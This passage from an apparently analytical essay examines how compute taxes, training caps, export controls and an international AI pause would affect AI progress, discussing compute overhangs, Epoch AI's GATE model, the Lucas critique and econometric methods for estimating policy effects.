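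To prevent relocation, the data centre bill would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean every other country. The ban would not affect chips already abroad or those made by Chinese companies, and a lot of hardware has got past the chip controls. The MIRI draft goes further by denying chips to countries that don't join, while letting members buy and use them under supervision. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. It is doubtful that a government that wanted to leave would comply, and Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

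### Would methods keep improving?

A cap on training compute doesn't stop developers from finding ways to use compute more efficiently. If algorithmic efficiency kept rising 3× a year, then in less than six years a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the effective compute of Grok 4, which used about 500 times as many FLOP. Developers could also save new methods to use after the cap ends.

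The next table extends the overhang formula to effective compute for a two-year pause. Without the pause, effective compute would grow 15× a year.

| Usable compute | Efficiency of methods | Jump in effective compute | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Stays the same | None | 2 years |
| Stays the same | Grows 3× a year | 9-fold | 1.2 years |
| Grows 2.5× a year | Grows 3× a year | 56-fold | 0.5 years |
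| Grows 5× a year | Stays the same | 25-fold | 0.8 years |

The 3× rate comes from a period when researchers had more compute every year. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked how much of that compute they needed. He listed 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each, he estimated the total operations used to develop it and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the improvements would have fit under various caps.

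Half of them would have been possible even if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or more than eight H100s at a time. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored. Barnett, who also co-wrote that draft, concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett's count has limits as a forecast. It gives a small improvement the same weight as a major one, so half of the innovations may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The compute behind the more demanding innovations doubled each year, which suggests that a fixed cap would exclude more of them over time. The count also covers research done without a cap, and researchers under one would have looked harder for ideas they could test on a few chips.

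Some improvements also matter less at small scale. Hans Gundlach and co-authors tested this in 2025 by removing well-known innovations from small models one at a time. These experiments and other published results accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the previous design grows with the size of the run. If so, methods would improve more slowly than 3× a year for models small enough to stay under a cap, and some of the gains would appear suddenly when developers could train large models again.

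### Researchers, compute and AI that does research

Companies under a cap could hire more researchers to make up for missing compute. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute K and research labour L matter equally, a standard formula for research output is:

R = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If compute stays fixed while research labour grows tenfold, output rises 4.3-fold when the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 2, but only 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5. As σ approaches zero, so does the gain from extra labour, because every new idea needs an experiment and there is no spare compute to run it.

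Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on research compute and wages to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. In their baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. In a second model, which accounted for the growing amount of compute needed each year for experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ was about zero. The two results have opposite implications for a cap, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are limited.

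The second result may also depend on there being no cap. When frontier runs grow 5× a year, a fixed stock of chips can run only a fifth as many frontier-scale experiments each year as the year before. If a cap stopped frontier runs from growing, that number would stay constant, and research might then continue at a steady pace even with σ near zero.

Substitution matters more now that AI systems do part of the research. Developers can add AI labour by running more copies of a model, which takes inference compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the possible bottlenecks as human labour, data, and compute for experiments, inference and training. A cap on training directly restricts only training compute, and it may free up chips for experiments and inference.

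*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better AI speeds up research. More efficient models do more work per chip, and more capable models take over tasks that only people could do before. The paper's model treats research tasks as complements, so progress on automated tasks is worth less while others still require people. A training cap would mostly block gains in capability. AI systems could still make research cheaper, but with diminishing returns as long as the same tasks required people. The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a cap could make worse.

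In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were unlikely to do much to advance AI research just by running. They warned that if this changed, governments would also have to control inference, which is harder to monitor and more intrusive to control. Companies now plan for that possibility. Lotz reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Larsen and Dean's cap covers inference that contributes to such research, so a company could not avoid the cap by replacing its staff with AI agents.

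### Advocates' replies

Advocates of a pause can answer the overhang objection by proposing limits on what would accumulate during the pause. The MIRI draft lets the council limit annual AI chip production, expressly to prevent a country from stockpiling enough chips to build superintelligence soon after leaving the agreement. Together with the ban on designing faster chips, this limit could keep h close to 1. The ban on research into training methods would do the same for algorithmic efficiency.

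Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no alternative if a halt is to last for decades. They also considered shutting down chip production and destroying existing chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough, and because people would lose the benefits of current AI. They therefore accept some overhang, and the safety of their agreement depends on inspections continuing to work.

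Another reply is that the overhang formula assumes the government removes the cap all at once. If the government instead let the largest permitted run grow 5× a year from the old level, a two-year pause would produce a two-year delay no matter how many chips had accumulated. Scher and colleagues' conditions for ending the halt include a single, internationally monitored project that proceeds cautiously, which would also prevent a race to use the stockpile. Either plan requires governments to keep enforcing limits while companies with large amounts of idle or underused hardware press for permission to use it.

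Advocates also value the time a pause provides. Even if it causes no lasting delay, governments and researchers get two years in which models are less capable than they would have been. That time is more useful if they can study the important safety problems on existing models than if those problems appear only in larger ones. Postponing the pause wouldn't avoid the overhang either, because inspectors would have more chips to find each year.

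Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to a pause for other reasons. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as its lead allowed. Investors who believed this plan would expect the pause to end if the talks failed, and so have a reason to keep building in the meantime.

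## Structural models of AI investment

A forecast of what a tax, cap or pause would do to compute has to include how investors and developers would respond. Lucas's answer was to model such decisions directly. A structural model of compute must specify who decides how much to spend, what they want, what limits them and what they expect, including what they expect governments to do. It also needs parameters that stay the same when policy changes. The speed of a given chip is a good candidate, but the share of revenue that a company spends on data centres is not, because the company can change it in response to a tax.

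The simple model used earlier for a developer's purchases takes the value of compute as given. In March 2025 Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which derives this value from the work AI could do in the world economy. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's equations.

### How GATE works

GATE describes a loop in which investment funds chips and research, which together increase effective compute. Effective compute automates work, which raises output, and part of that output funds more investment.

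The equation for software research is:

S′/S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 at the start of 2025, and S′/S is its growth rate. I is annual spending on software research. The exponent λ determines how much extra spending speeds up progress, and φ determines how much harder progress gets as researchers use up the easier ideas. The constant θ sets the overall pace. With the default values, λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%, while each doubling of S slows it by 20%. Efficiency roughly doubles every year at first, but research spending would have to grow about fivefold a year to sustain that rate. Anyone who extends the trend in algorithmic efficiency is therefore assuming, if GATE is right, that research budgets will grow very fast.

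Hardware efficiency, H, follows an equation of the same form with its own parameters. It measures how many operations a year a dollar's worth of chips can perform. The world's stock of computing hardware, Q, then changes as follows:

Q′ = X × H − δ × Q

Q′ is the yearly change in the stock, X is the value of new chips at their base price, and δ is the share of the stock lost each year to breakdowns and obsolescence, 30% by default.

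Buying quickly costs more than the base price, because chip factories and their suppliers take years to expand. If x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, buyers pay the base price multiplied by:

((a × x + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

Here a is the time in years that the industry needs to expand comfortably, and χ determines how steeply costs rise beyond that pace. With the defaults of a = 2 and χ = 4, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the base price, and adding as much as already exists costs 10 times the base price.

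Effective compute is C = Q × S. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware affects only new purchases. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, considered this distinction essential and knew of no earlier model that included it.

Some of the effective compute goes into training and the rest into running models. The share of the economy's tasks that AI can do, f, depends on the largest training run:

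f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(Z / Z₀) / log(Z₁ / Z₀)

Z is the effective compute of the largest training run, increased to allow for models that reason longer on each task. Below Z₀, the share of tasks AI can do, f, stays at its starting value f₀ of 10%. At Z₁, AI can do every task. By default, Z₀ is about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP and Z₁ about 3 × 10³⁶, so each tenfold increase in Z between them automates roughly another 15% of tasks.

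Output, Y, depends on labour and capital:

Y = A × W^(1 − α) × K^α

A is general productivity, which GATE holds constant. K is capital other than chips, and α (0.35 by default) is the percentage by which output rises when K rises 1%. W is the combined work of people and "digital workers", the running copies of AI models. Tasks are complements, so the tasks only people can do limit how much the others add to W. If AI supplied unlimited labour for a third of tasks, W would grow to 1.9 times its size if the displaced people stopped working, or 2.8 times if they moved to the remaining tasks.

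A single imaginary planner makes all the choices. Each year it divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides compute between training and use. It aims to maximise the sum over all future years t of:

e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year. Population grows at rate n, 0.25% a year. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the basic version, the planner knows the whole future, including how much compute it will take to automate each task.

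### A tax on compute

Erdil and colleagues suggest that users try out policies such as caps on training runs and taxes on hardware. If a government permanently added 25% to the cost of new chips, an analyst with only a trend line might shift the line down and keep its slope. The simple developer model predicts the same change for a constant charge.

In GATE, the tax also changes the growth rate. The planner buys chips until the last one costs as much as it is worth, and that cost depends on how fast the stock is growing. World capacity has been growing about 3.3× a year. If we start from that rate and hold the value of an extra chip fixed, the tax cuts purchases by about 10% and slows growth to 2.9× a year. This is only the initial response, but even a constant tax can slow growth while the stock adjusts.

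The tax also makes software research a more attractive use of the next dollar, because chips are more expensive, but a less valuable one, because there will be fewer chips for better software to run on. Even if the planner raised its software budget by half, algorithmic efficiency would grow only 74% a year instead of 70%, because λ is so low. With λ = 1, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would grow 105% a year.

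Output hardly reacts for some time. At GATE's default settings, AI can't do any new tasks until the largest training run is more than 200 times the size of Gemini Ultra's, even with the maximum allowance for longer reasoning. Until then, the planner is investing for later returns. Once automation begins, the delay compounds, because less compute means fewer automated tasks, less output, and less money for chips and research.

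The planner looks ahead, so it also stocks up before a tax it expects and delays purchases until a temporary one ends, as real buyers have reason to do. A trend line with a fixed downward shift would miss both responses.

In a model with a single decision-maker, a tax gives the planner no reason to change its behaviour, because the planner also receives the revenue. To get any of these results, the model's user has to treat the revenue as lost or make the planner act as if chips cost more than they do. Golub pointed out that the planner set-up leaves out taxes and subsidies, and recommended adding them because policy discussions would be one of the model's main uses.

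### What a single planner leaves out

Economists often study a planner because, under ideal conditions, competitive markets produce the same result. Golub notes that this would hold in GATE if markets were sufficiently complete, except for research benefits that spill over to others. But most of the behaviour that has complicated compute policy so far comes from conflicting interests, which GATE does not include.

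The model has no rival developers, so nobody expands for fear of falling behind, holds back an AI system, or overinvests in the hope of a monopoly. It also has no rival states and treats all the world's chips as one stock, so it cannot represent export controls on one country, smuggling, or renting chips through a third country. Training continuously adds compute to a single largest run, so no developer can stop just short of a legal threshold.

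A cap on training is easier to represent, but the planner always obeys it. The planner would also get around the cap by substituting inference for training. Under the default settings, longer reasoning can make a model perform as if it had been trained with up to about 300 times as much compute.

GATE's treatment of research also limits its use for analyzing the same policies. Its equation for software progress includes money but not chips, so a compute tax doesn't make research more expensive in the model, even though real experiments need chips. Greenblatt, another of Epoch AI's reviewers, objected that the model doesn't separate the compute used in experiments from other compute, or properly account for AI systems becoming better researchers. The model therefore can't show whether a cap on training would free up chips for experiments, and it probably exaggerates how easily research could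 make up for taxed hardware.

Nor is GATE fully independent of the trends it might replace:

| Input | Default | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth rate of algorithmic efficiency | 70% a year | Recent trend |
| Initial growth rate of hardware efficiency | 27.5% a year | Recent trend |
| Response of software progress to spending (λ) | 0.14 | Data on the chess program Stockfish, adjusted for the cost of researchers |
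| Steepness of the cost of rapid expansion (χ) | 4 | Judgement about the chip supply chain |
| Training compute needed to automate all tasks | 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP | Estimates based on human brains and evolution |

Epoch AI calculates the constant θ, without separate evidence for its value, by rearranging the research equation so that $5 billion a year of software research produces 70% growth. GATE is therefore bound to match the trend at the start, and θ, supposedly a structural constant, would change if analysts updated the trend. Epoch AI now often uses a faster rate of algorithmic progress, 3× a year. To match that rate, θ would have to be 57% higher with the same research budget, or the budget would have to be 25 times as large with the same θ.

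This doesn't make the model circular, because the trend sets the starting speed, while λ, φ and χ determine how the speed responds to policy. But these parameters have the weakest evidence, and a good fit to past growth provides little information about them.

### Recommended and actual investment

Optimal AI investment in GATE is far higher than what investors actually spend. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the optimum for 2025 was $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output. Epoch AI had estimated actual spending on compute at about $200 billion in 2024, less than a hundredth as much. Spending has risen since, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that by June 2026 the boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP. But even $1 trillion a year would be less than 1% of world output.

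The planner's large budget follows from the model's assumptions. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all their work. If the planner is certain that enough compute will achieve this, getting there even a few years sooner is worth trillions. The planner also doesn't have to borrow the money or persuade shareholders.

Epoch AI built optional modules to make these assumptions less extreme. One divides the return that the planner expects from research by a wedge, ξ, to imitate companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. With ξ = 10, the planner expects only a tenth of the return. The planner never revises its plan, even when research turns out better than expected. This is an odd assumption for a model meant to capture expectations, and Erdil and colleagues adopted it partly because recalculating the plan every year would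 take much more computing.

In the uncertainty module, the planner doesn't know how far automation can go. It assigns a probability to each of several possible limits and rules out each limit once larger models pass it. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assign a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. The research wedge alone barely changed investment in 2025, but the two modules together lowered it from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still about 80 times Epoch AI's estimate of actual spending in 2024.

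Neither module includes uncertainty about policy, though a similar set of probabilities could cover future taxes or caps. Such policies may matter more to an investor planning a data centre than the limits of automation in the distant future.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several other reasons for the gap, including expected regulation, the cost of robots for physical work, investors' dislike of unfamiliar risks, and errors in the model that investors can see. They can't say which is most important. They conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, though they acknowledge that AI's harms could outweigh the case for investing more. The gap could equally mean that GATE describes investors badly. Potlogea and Ho consider its default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, also calls the initial jump in investment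 unrealistic and advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

The gap between the investment GATE's planner chooses and what companies spend is a serious problem for predicting the effects of policy. GATE could still predict the percentage change in investment under a tax if whatever holds investment down reduces it by the same percentage with or without the tax. But if companies spend less than the planner because they can't borrow more, a tax that reduces their profits could cut investment by much more than GATE predicts.

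Some economists instead start from actual investment and infer the beliefs that would justify it. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises an analysis in which AI companies' spending makes sense only if they expect productivity in their sector to rise by about 170%. This approach avoids GATE's most obvious failure because the model fits actual spending from the start. But the inferred beliefs also include expectations about policy. If investors are holding back because they fear a pause, an economist using this method would mistake that fear for doubts about the technology.

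### Other models of AI progress

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, was an important predecessor of GATE. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

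In Davidson's model, software and hardware efficiency respond to research spending, much as in GATE, and AI speeds up research as it takes over more of the work. But Davidson assumes how fast human investment rises instead of deriving it from companies' profits. Investment accelerates once AI is useful enough for companies and governments to notice its potential.

A 25% charge on compute would reduce the operations per dollar by a fifth. In a simple version of Davidson's model without automation, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the charge would cause a delay of a little over two months. The charge would not change spending in the model unless the user adjusted it by hand, so for this policy the result is the same as shifting a trend line.

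The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario, has a model that focuses on research inside a leading AI company. In the model, software progress depends on researchers, compute for experiments, and AI systems' growing ability to write code and choose which experiments to run. The model takes the company's compute and workforce from the group's separate projections.

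| Model | What the model calculates | What the user assumes or extrapolates |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | Spending on chips and research, hardware and software efficiency, automation, output | Population, general productivity, compute needed for automation |
| Davidson | Hardware and software efficiency, automation, output | How fast human investment rises, compute needed for automation |
| AI Futures Project | Software progress, automation of AI research | Growth of compute and workforce |

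An analyst could use the AI Futures Project's model to study how a given cut in compute would slow research, but would need another model to predict how much a policy would cut compute. The AI Futures Project's model has a narrower scope than GATE, which lets it include experiments that GATE leaves out. It would be difficult to model how developers choose to divide compute between experiments and training, because a simulated developer that wanted only the best possible model at the end of the year would do nothing but experiments for months, then switch entirely to training.

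Agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both draw on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 work on "biological anchors". GATE takes its estimate of the compute needed for full automation from that work, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out Davidson's equations, names it as one of its foundations.

### When structural parameters move

Macroeconomists have used structural models for decades. After the Lucas critique, many turned to dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms pursue explicit goals, form expectations and face random shocks. Central banks adopted these models partly because their parameters were supposed to stay the same when policy changed.

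V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan argued in 2009 that the leading models of this type were not yet useful for policy analysis. Their examples included a model of the American economy by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, which Epoch AI cites to support its value for η. To fit the data, Smets and Wouters included random shocks to the wages workers demand. The shocks fit the data equally well whether they represent changes in unions' bargaining power, which policy should try to offset, or changes in how much people value their free time, which it should not.

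GATE's research wedge is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a modeller chose ξ to make the planner's research spending match what companies spend. The same ξ would fit whether companies underinvest because competitors copy their discoveries or invest less because they rightly doubt the planner's forecast of automation. A subsidy would help in the first case but waste money in the second.

Other parameters can change with policy even when their meaning is clear. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008) estimated a DSGE model on American data. They let its parameters drift over time and assumed that people in the model knew about the drift. The parameters describing how firms and households set prices and wages changed considerably, and the changes were correlated with inflation.

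Many such models use Guillermo Calvo's simplifying assumption that each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any period. Real firms can reprice more often when inflation is high, so this chance may depend on monetary policy. Lucas's objection therefore also applies to these models, which were meant to answer it. The correlation between inflation and repricing doesn't prove that policy changes how often firms reprice, but it makes it risky to use the estimated chance to predict the effects of a very different inflation rate.

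GATE's rate of hardware loss, δ, could fail in the same way. Epoch AI based the 30% figure on failures among graphics chips in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. But owners also decide when to repair a chip and when to scrap it. If a government banned new chips, old ones would become more valuable and owners would take better care of them. After two years without new chips, a loss rate of 30% would leave 55% of the world's stock, and a rate of 20% would leave 67%. The time chip factories need to expand, a, could also change, for example if governments issued building permits faster.

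A model whose parameters change with policy can still give good advice. Cogley and Yagihashi (2011), in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, note that estimated parameters are strictly invariant only if the model is correct, and no model is. They simulated a central bank that relied on a model with the wrong Phillips curve. The parameters moved when policy changed, but the model was still a useful guide. Yagihashi (2011), in a follow-up of the same title, got a similar result with a model that misrepresented credit. The parameters shifted a lot when the inflation target changed, but the shift added little to the harm done by bad policy.

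These results offer GATE only limited support. In both simulations, the central bank's model was wrong about one part of an economy that it otherwise described well. GATE leaves out the companies and governments whose conflicts have shaped compute policy, and its investment figures are far from actual levels.

### The case for an explicit model

The best defence of GATE is that its users can find out which assumption produces a result. Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as forecasts conditional on the chosen settings, not as its own predictions. Golub similarly said that the model's disputed equations gave economists "a starting point to argue about". A trend line also contains assumptions about costs, research and investors' expectations, but nobody can change them one at a time.

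The initial effect of the 25% tax depends heavily on the cost of expanding quickly, for which Epoch AI gives a range of values. The table starts from a stock of compute growing 3.3× a year and again holds the value of an extra chip fixed.

| Settings | Cost of expanding at 3.3× a year, compared with the base price | Initial fall in chip purchases | Growth under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (χ = 3, a = 1) | 3 times | 18% | 2.5× a year |
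| Default (χ = 4, a = 2) | 21 times | 10% | 2.9× a year |
| High (χ = 5, a = 4) | About 550 times | 6% | 3.0× a year |

These settings can be checked against chip prices. Epoch AI took its base price from the H100, at $30,000 to $40,000 per chip. World capacity grew about 3.3× a year, and buyers paid far less than 21 times that price, even including buildings and power. The low settings are much closer to what happened, and they imply that the tax would reduce purchases by almost twice as much as under the default settings. Anyone using GATE to argue that a compute tax would have little effect would first have to explain why expansion has cost so much less than it does in the model.

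## Estimating policy effects without a full structural model

GATE depends on parameters that nobody has measured well, such as the cost of expanding chip production quickly. Macroeconomists have the same problem with their structural models, so some estimate a policy's effects directly from people's responses to earlier policies. This takes less theory, but it works only for certain kinds of policy.

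### When a policy is small enough

Sims argued that people treat many policy changes as ordinary variation. Leeper and Zha's *Modest policy interventions* (2003) turned his argument into a test a central bank could run before acting.

They divided a policy's effect into a direct effect, which a model fitted to past data can predict, and an expectations-formation effect, which arises when the policy changes people's view of how policy is made.

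The test checks whether the direct effect would be unusual by past standards. A policy surprise is a departure from what people would have predicted from the usual rule, measured in standard deviations of past surprises. Suppose a surprise of one standard deviation changes output by Cₛ after s months, and the central bank plans surprises of e₁ to e_K over the next K months. The test statistic is:

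Z = (C₀ × e_K + C₁ × e_(K−1) + … + C_(K−1) × e₁) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_(K−1)²)

The numerator is the plan's effect after K months, and the denominator is the typical effect of K months of ordinary surprises. Leeper and Zha call a policy modest if Z stays well within 2 in either direction. A larger value would be rare under the usual policy, so people would have reason to suspect the policy had changed.

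If every surprise has the same lasting effect and every planned surprise has size e, the formula simplifies to e × √K. A surprise of two-thirds of a standard deviation is unremarkable in any one month, but repeating it for 48 months gives a Z of 4.6.

Leeper and Zha simulated an economy in which the central bank occasionally switches between slow and fast money growth, and people have to infer the current policy from the data. The table shows the effects on output after four years, in standard deviations of the direct effect.

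| Simulated policy | Direct effect | Effect of changed expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Small surprise every month for four years | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| Same total, all in the first four months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Small surprise every month, with the two policies more alike | 3.32 | −0.06 |

In the first case, people became almost certain that policy had changed, and their response cancelled the whole direct effect. The large, brief surprises changed people's beliefs faster, but those beliefs reverted when the surprises stopped. Small, persistent policies are therefore a greater risk to a fitted model than large, brief ones. The last row shows that a high Z is only a warning, because people's response hardly matters if the policy they come to expect is close to the old one.

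A modest policy can still have important effects. In October 1990 some Federal Reserve officials worried about higher inflation. Leeper and Zha calculated that raising rates by three-quarters of a point over two months would have been modest, with Z no larger than 1.5, but would have raised the chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% on the path the Fed chose to 53%. Holding the rate at 8.2% for four years would have been far from modest, with a Z of −7 for output, because people expected the Fed to respond to the economy.

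### A reporting duty, a chip licence and a pause

A duty to report large training runs comes closest to a modest policy. If complying cost $1 million on a $170 million run, it would add 0.6% to the cost of the run. Developers have seen much larger changes in the price of compute, and the EU, California and New York already impose similar duties. The trend should therefore continue under another such duty, unless developers took it as a first step towards licensing large runs.

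A change to one chip's licence is harder to classify. The H20 restriction of 2025 lasted about three months, so it resembled the large, brief surprises in the simulation. A series of small restrictions could cause larger forecast errors, because Chinese buyers might conclude that American chips will never be a secure supply and commit to Huawei's. Leeper and Zha also warn that their test can mislead when people aren't confident about the current policy, and after four years of revisions few chip buyers can be confident about export rules.

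No past surprise resembles a global pause, so there is no spread to compare the pause with, and Z has no finite value. Announcing the pause in advance would not make it more modest. Harrison (2014) argues that economists should apply the same test to simulations of announced policies, since an announcement can also change people's beliefs about how policy is made.

Even for the smaller policies, the test can only be rough. Leeper and Zha had 477 months of data and a single instrument, the interest rate. The US government has made about ten notable changes to its chip rules since 2022, and these have no common unit because some set performance limits and others set quotas or licensing conditions. Even if an analyst could put ten surprises on one scale, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. A policy with a measured Z of 2 could then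 have a true Z from 1.1 to 2.9.

### Combining responses to past surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, showed that economists can sometimes use the effects of past policy surprises to predict the effects of a new policy rule, even a large change. To do this, they need evidence about surprises that people learned of at the same time but that took effect at different dates.

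An invented example with a charge on chips shows the steps. Suppose an economist has estimated how buyers responded to two kinds of surprise:

- An unexpected 1% charge for the current year lowered purchases by 0.8% that year and raised them by 0.3% the next, because some buyers waited.
- News of a 1% charge for the following year raised purchases by 0.5% at once, because buyers stocked up, and lowered them by 1.2% when the charge began.

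An AI boom now raises purchases 20% above normal for two years. The government considers a rule that sets the charge at half a percent for every percent by which purchases exceed normal. If x₁ and x₂ are purchases above normal in the two years, and c₁ and c₂ are the charges, then:

x₁ = 20 − 0.8c₁ + 0.5c₂

x₂ = 20 + 0.3c₁ − 1.2c₂

c₁ = 0.5x₁ and c₂ = 0.5x₂

The first two equations combine the estimated responses, and the last two impose the new rule in both years. The solution is a charge of 8.4% in the first year and 7.0% in the second.

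| Method | Purchases above normal, first year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 20% | 20% |
| McKay and Wolf | 16.8% | 14.1% |
| A new surprise each year | 14.3% | 15.8% |

The economist did not have to model why buyers respond as they do, because buyers who expect charges of 8.4% and 7.0% should behave the same way whether the charges come from a rule or from separate announcements. The last row uses an older method from Sims and Zha, which needs only the first kind of surprise and applies a new one each year. It leaves out first-year stockpiling because buyers in that calculation never expect the second charge.

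McKay and Wolf proved the result for any number of periods, but an exact answer requires a different surprise for every future date. When fewer surprises are available, they choose the combination that comes closest to the new rule. Using two published series of US monetary surprises, one with brief effects on interest rates and one with gradual effects, they closely reproduced several alternative rules, but not a fixed interest rate.

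### Whether chip controls meet the conditions

The method requires that policy affect people only through the path they expect the policy instrument to take. It also requires the economy to respond roughly linearly, so that doubling a surprise doubles its effect and reversing the surprise reverses the effect.

Chip controls don't fit the second condition well because most of them are hard limits. Lowering a performance limit has no direct effect until it reaches a chip that people want to buy, which it then removes from the market. Sellers can also redesign a chip to fit, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20. A small change in the limit can therefore have a large effect or almost none. A tariff would suit the method better. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes a 25% American tariff on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China,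 but there has been only one such tariff.

Legal uncertainty makes policy effects even harder to estimate. In a linear model, only the average expected policy matters, so a guaranteed 10% charge has the same effect as a 50% chance of a 20% charge. But a company deciding whether to build a data centre won't treat a guaranteed small restriction and a 50% chance of a ban as equivalent, because it can't easily recover its money if the ban comes. Researchers also don't know what companies expected, and for a time it was unclear even whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences.

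Foreign retaliation violates the assumption that a policy rule affects outcomes only through the expected path of its instrument. The estimated responses would include the Chinese government's reactions if it responded only to the expected supply of chips, but it has also responded to what a rule revealed about American intentions and to other disputes, such as the one over rare earths. McKay and Wolf exclude models in which people learn something from a policy beyond its effect on the instrument, because the same path can then have different effects under different rules. Easing the controls also has not simply reversed the effects of tightening them, since Beijing restricted the H20 after Washington allowed it again.

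McKay and Wolf say their method suits changes in how policy responds to booms and slumps, but is less suited to policies that alter the economy's long-run state, such as a new inflation target. The method is therefore less suited to a lasting cap on training runs, which is meant to alter the long-run state.

### Working with less evidence

Martin Beraja developed another such method. According to McKay and Wolf, it needs less evidence about news of future policy than their own method does, but it needs stronger exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that certain variables don't directly affect certain decisions. For chips, an analyst might have to assume that Chinese developers' purchases depend on prices and their own revenue, but not directly on American developers' spending. That assumption would be hard to defend because companies in this industry expand to keep up with rivals.

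A more recent approach uses local projections, which are separate regressions of an outcome one month after a surprise, two months after, and so on. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, used them to estimate the effect of temporarily changing the path of policy. For example, he estimated that if the Fed had started its post-pandemic interest rate increases in November 2021 instead of February 2022, inflation would have been lower but economic activity would have fallen further.

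Wang proved that if people's decision-making stays the same under the new policy, any two models with the same responses to surprises give the same answer, so their agreement is not extra evidence that the answer is right. He also found that assuming a string of surprises is least believable when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction. American chip restrictions before 2025 mostly fit that description.

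Governments must then decide how much weight to give an uncertain estimate. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) compares two ways of choosing an interest rate path. A "plug-in" policymaker treats the estimated effects as exact, while a Bayesian one allows for their uncertainty. In simulations based on American data, the Bayesian choice had lower expected losses in at least 95% of cases. The plug-in choice's median excess loss was nearly eight times that of the Bayesian choice when policy came as a surprise, and three times when the central bank announced it.

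Allowing for uncertainty usually means moving a noisy estimate towards a more typical value. Suppose that one rule change seems to have reduced chip purchases by 40%, with a standard error of 30 points, and that an analyst's prior estimate for such rules is zero with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best estimate is then:

40% × 20² / (20² + 30²) ≈ 12%

A government that planned around the full 40% would probably get a smaller effect. But this estimate depends heavily on the prior, and there are few comparable policies to base one on.

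### Export rules as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for some people and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups much as they would in a real experiment. Export rules look promising because they have known dates and apply to particular countries. The usual estimate is:

effect = (China after − China before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

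The estimated effect depends on which outcome researchers measure. Epoch AI estimates that the A800 and H800 made up about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre sales until the United States banned them in October 2023, and that the H20 made up about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025. By that measure, the 2023 rule cut China's share of sales by a third. But Nvidia's total sales were growing quickly, so its revenue from China may not have fallen. The share also does not reflect the H20's weaker arithmetic performance, or include smuggled and rented chips.

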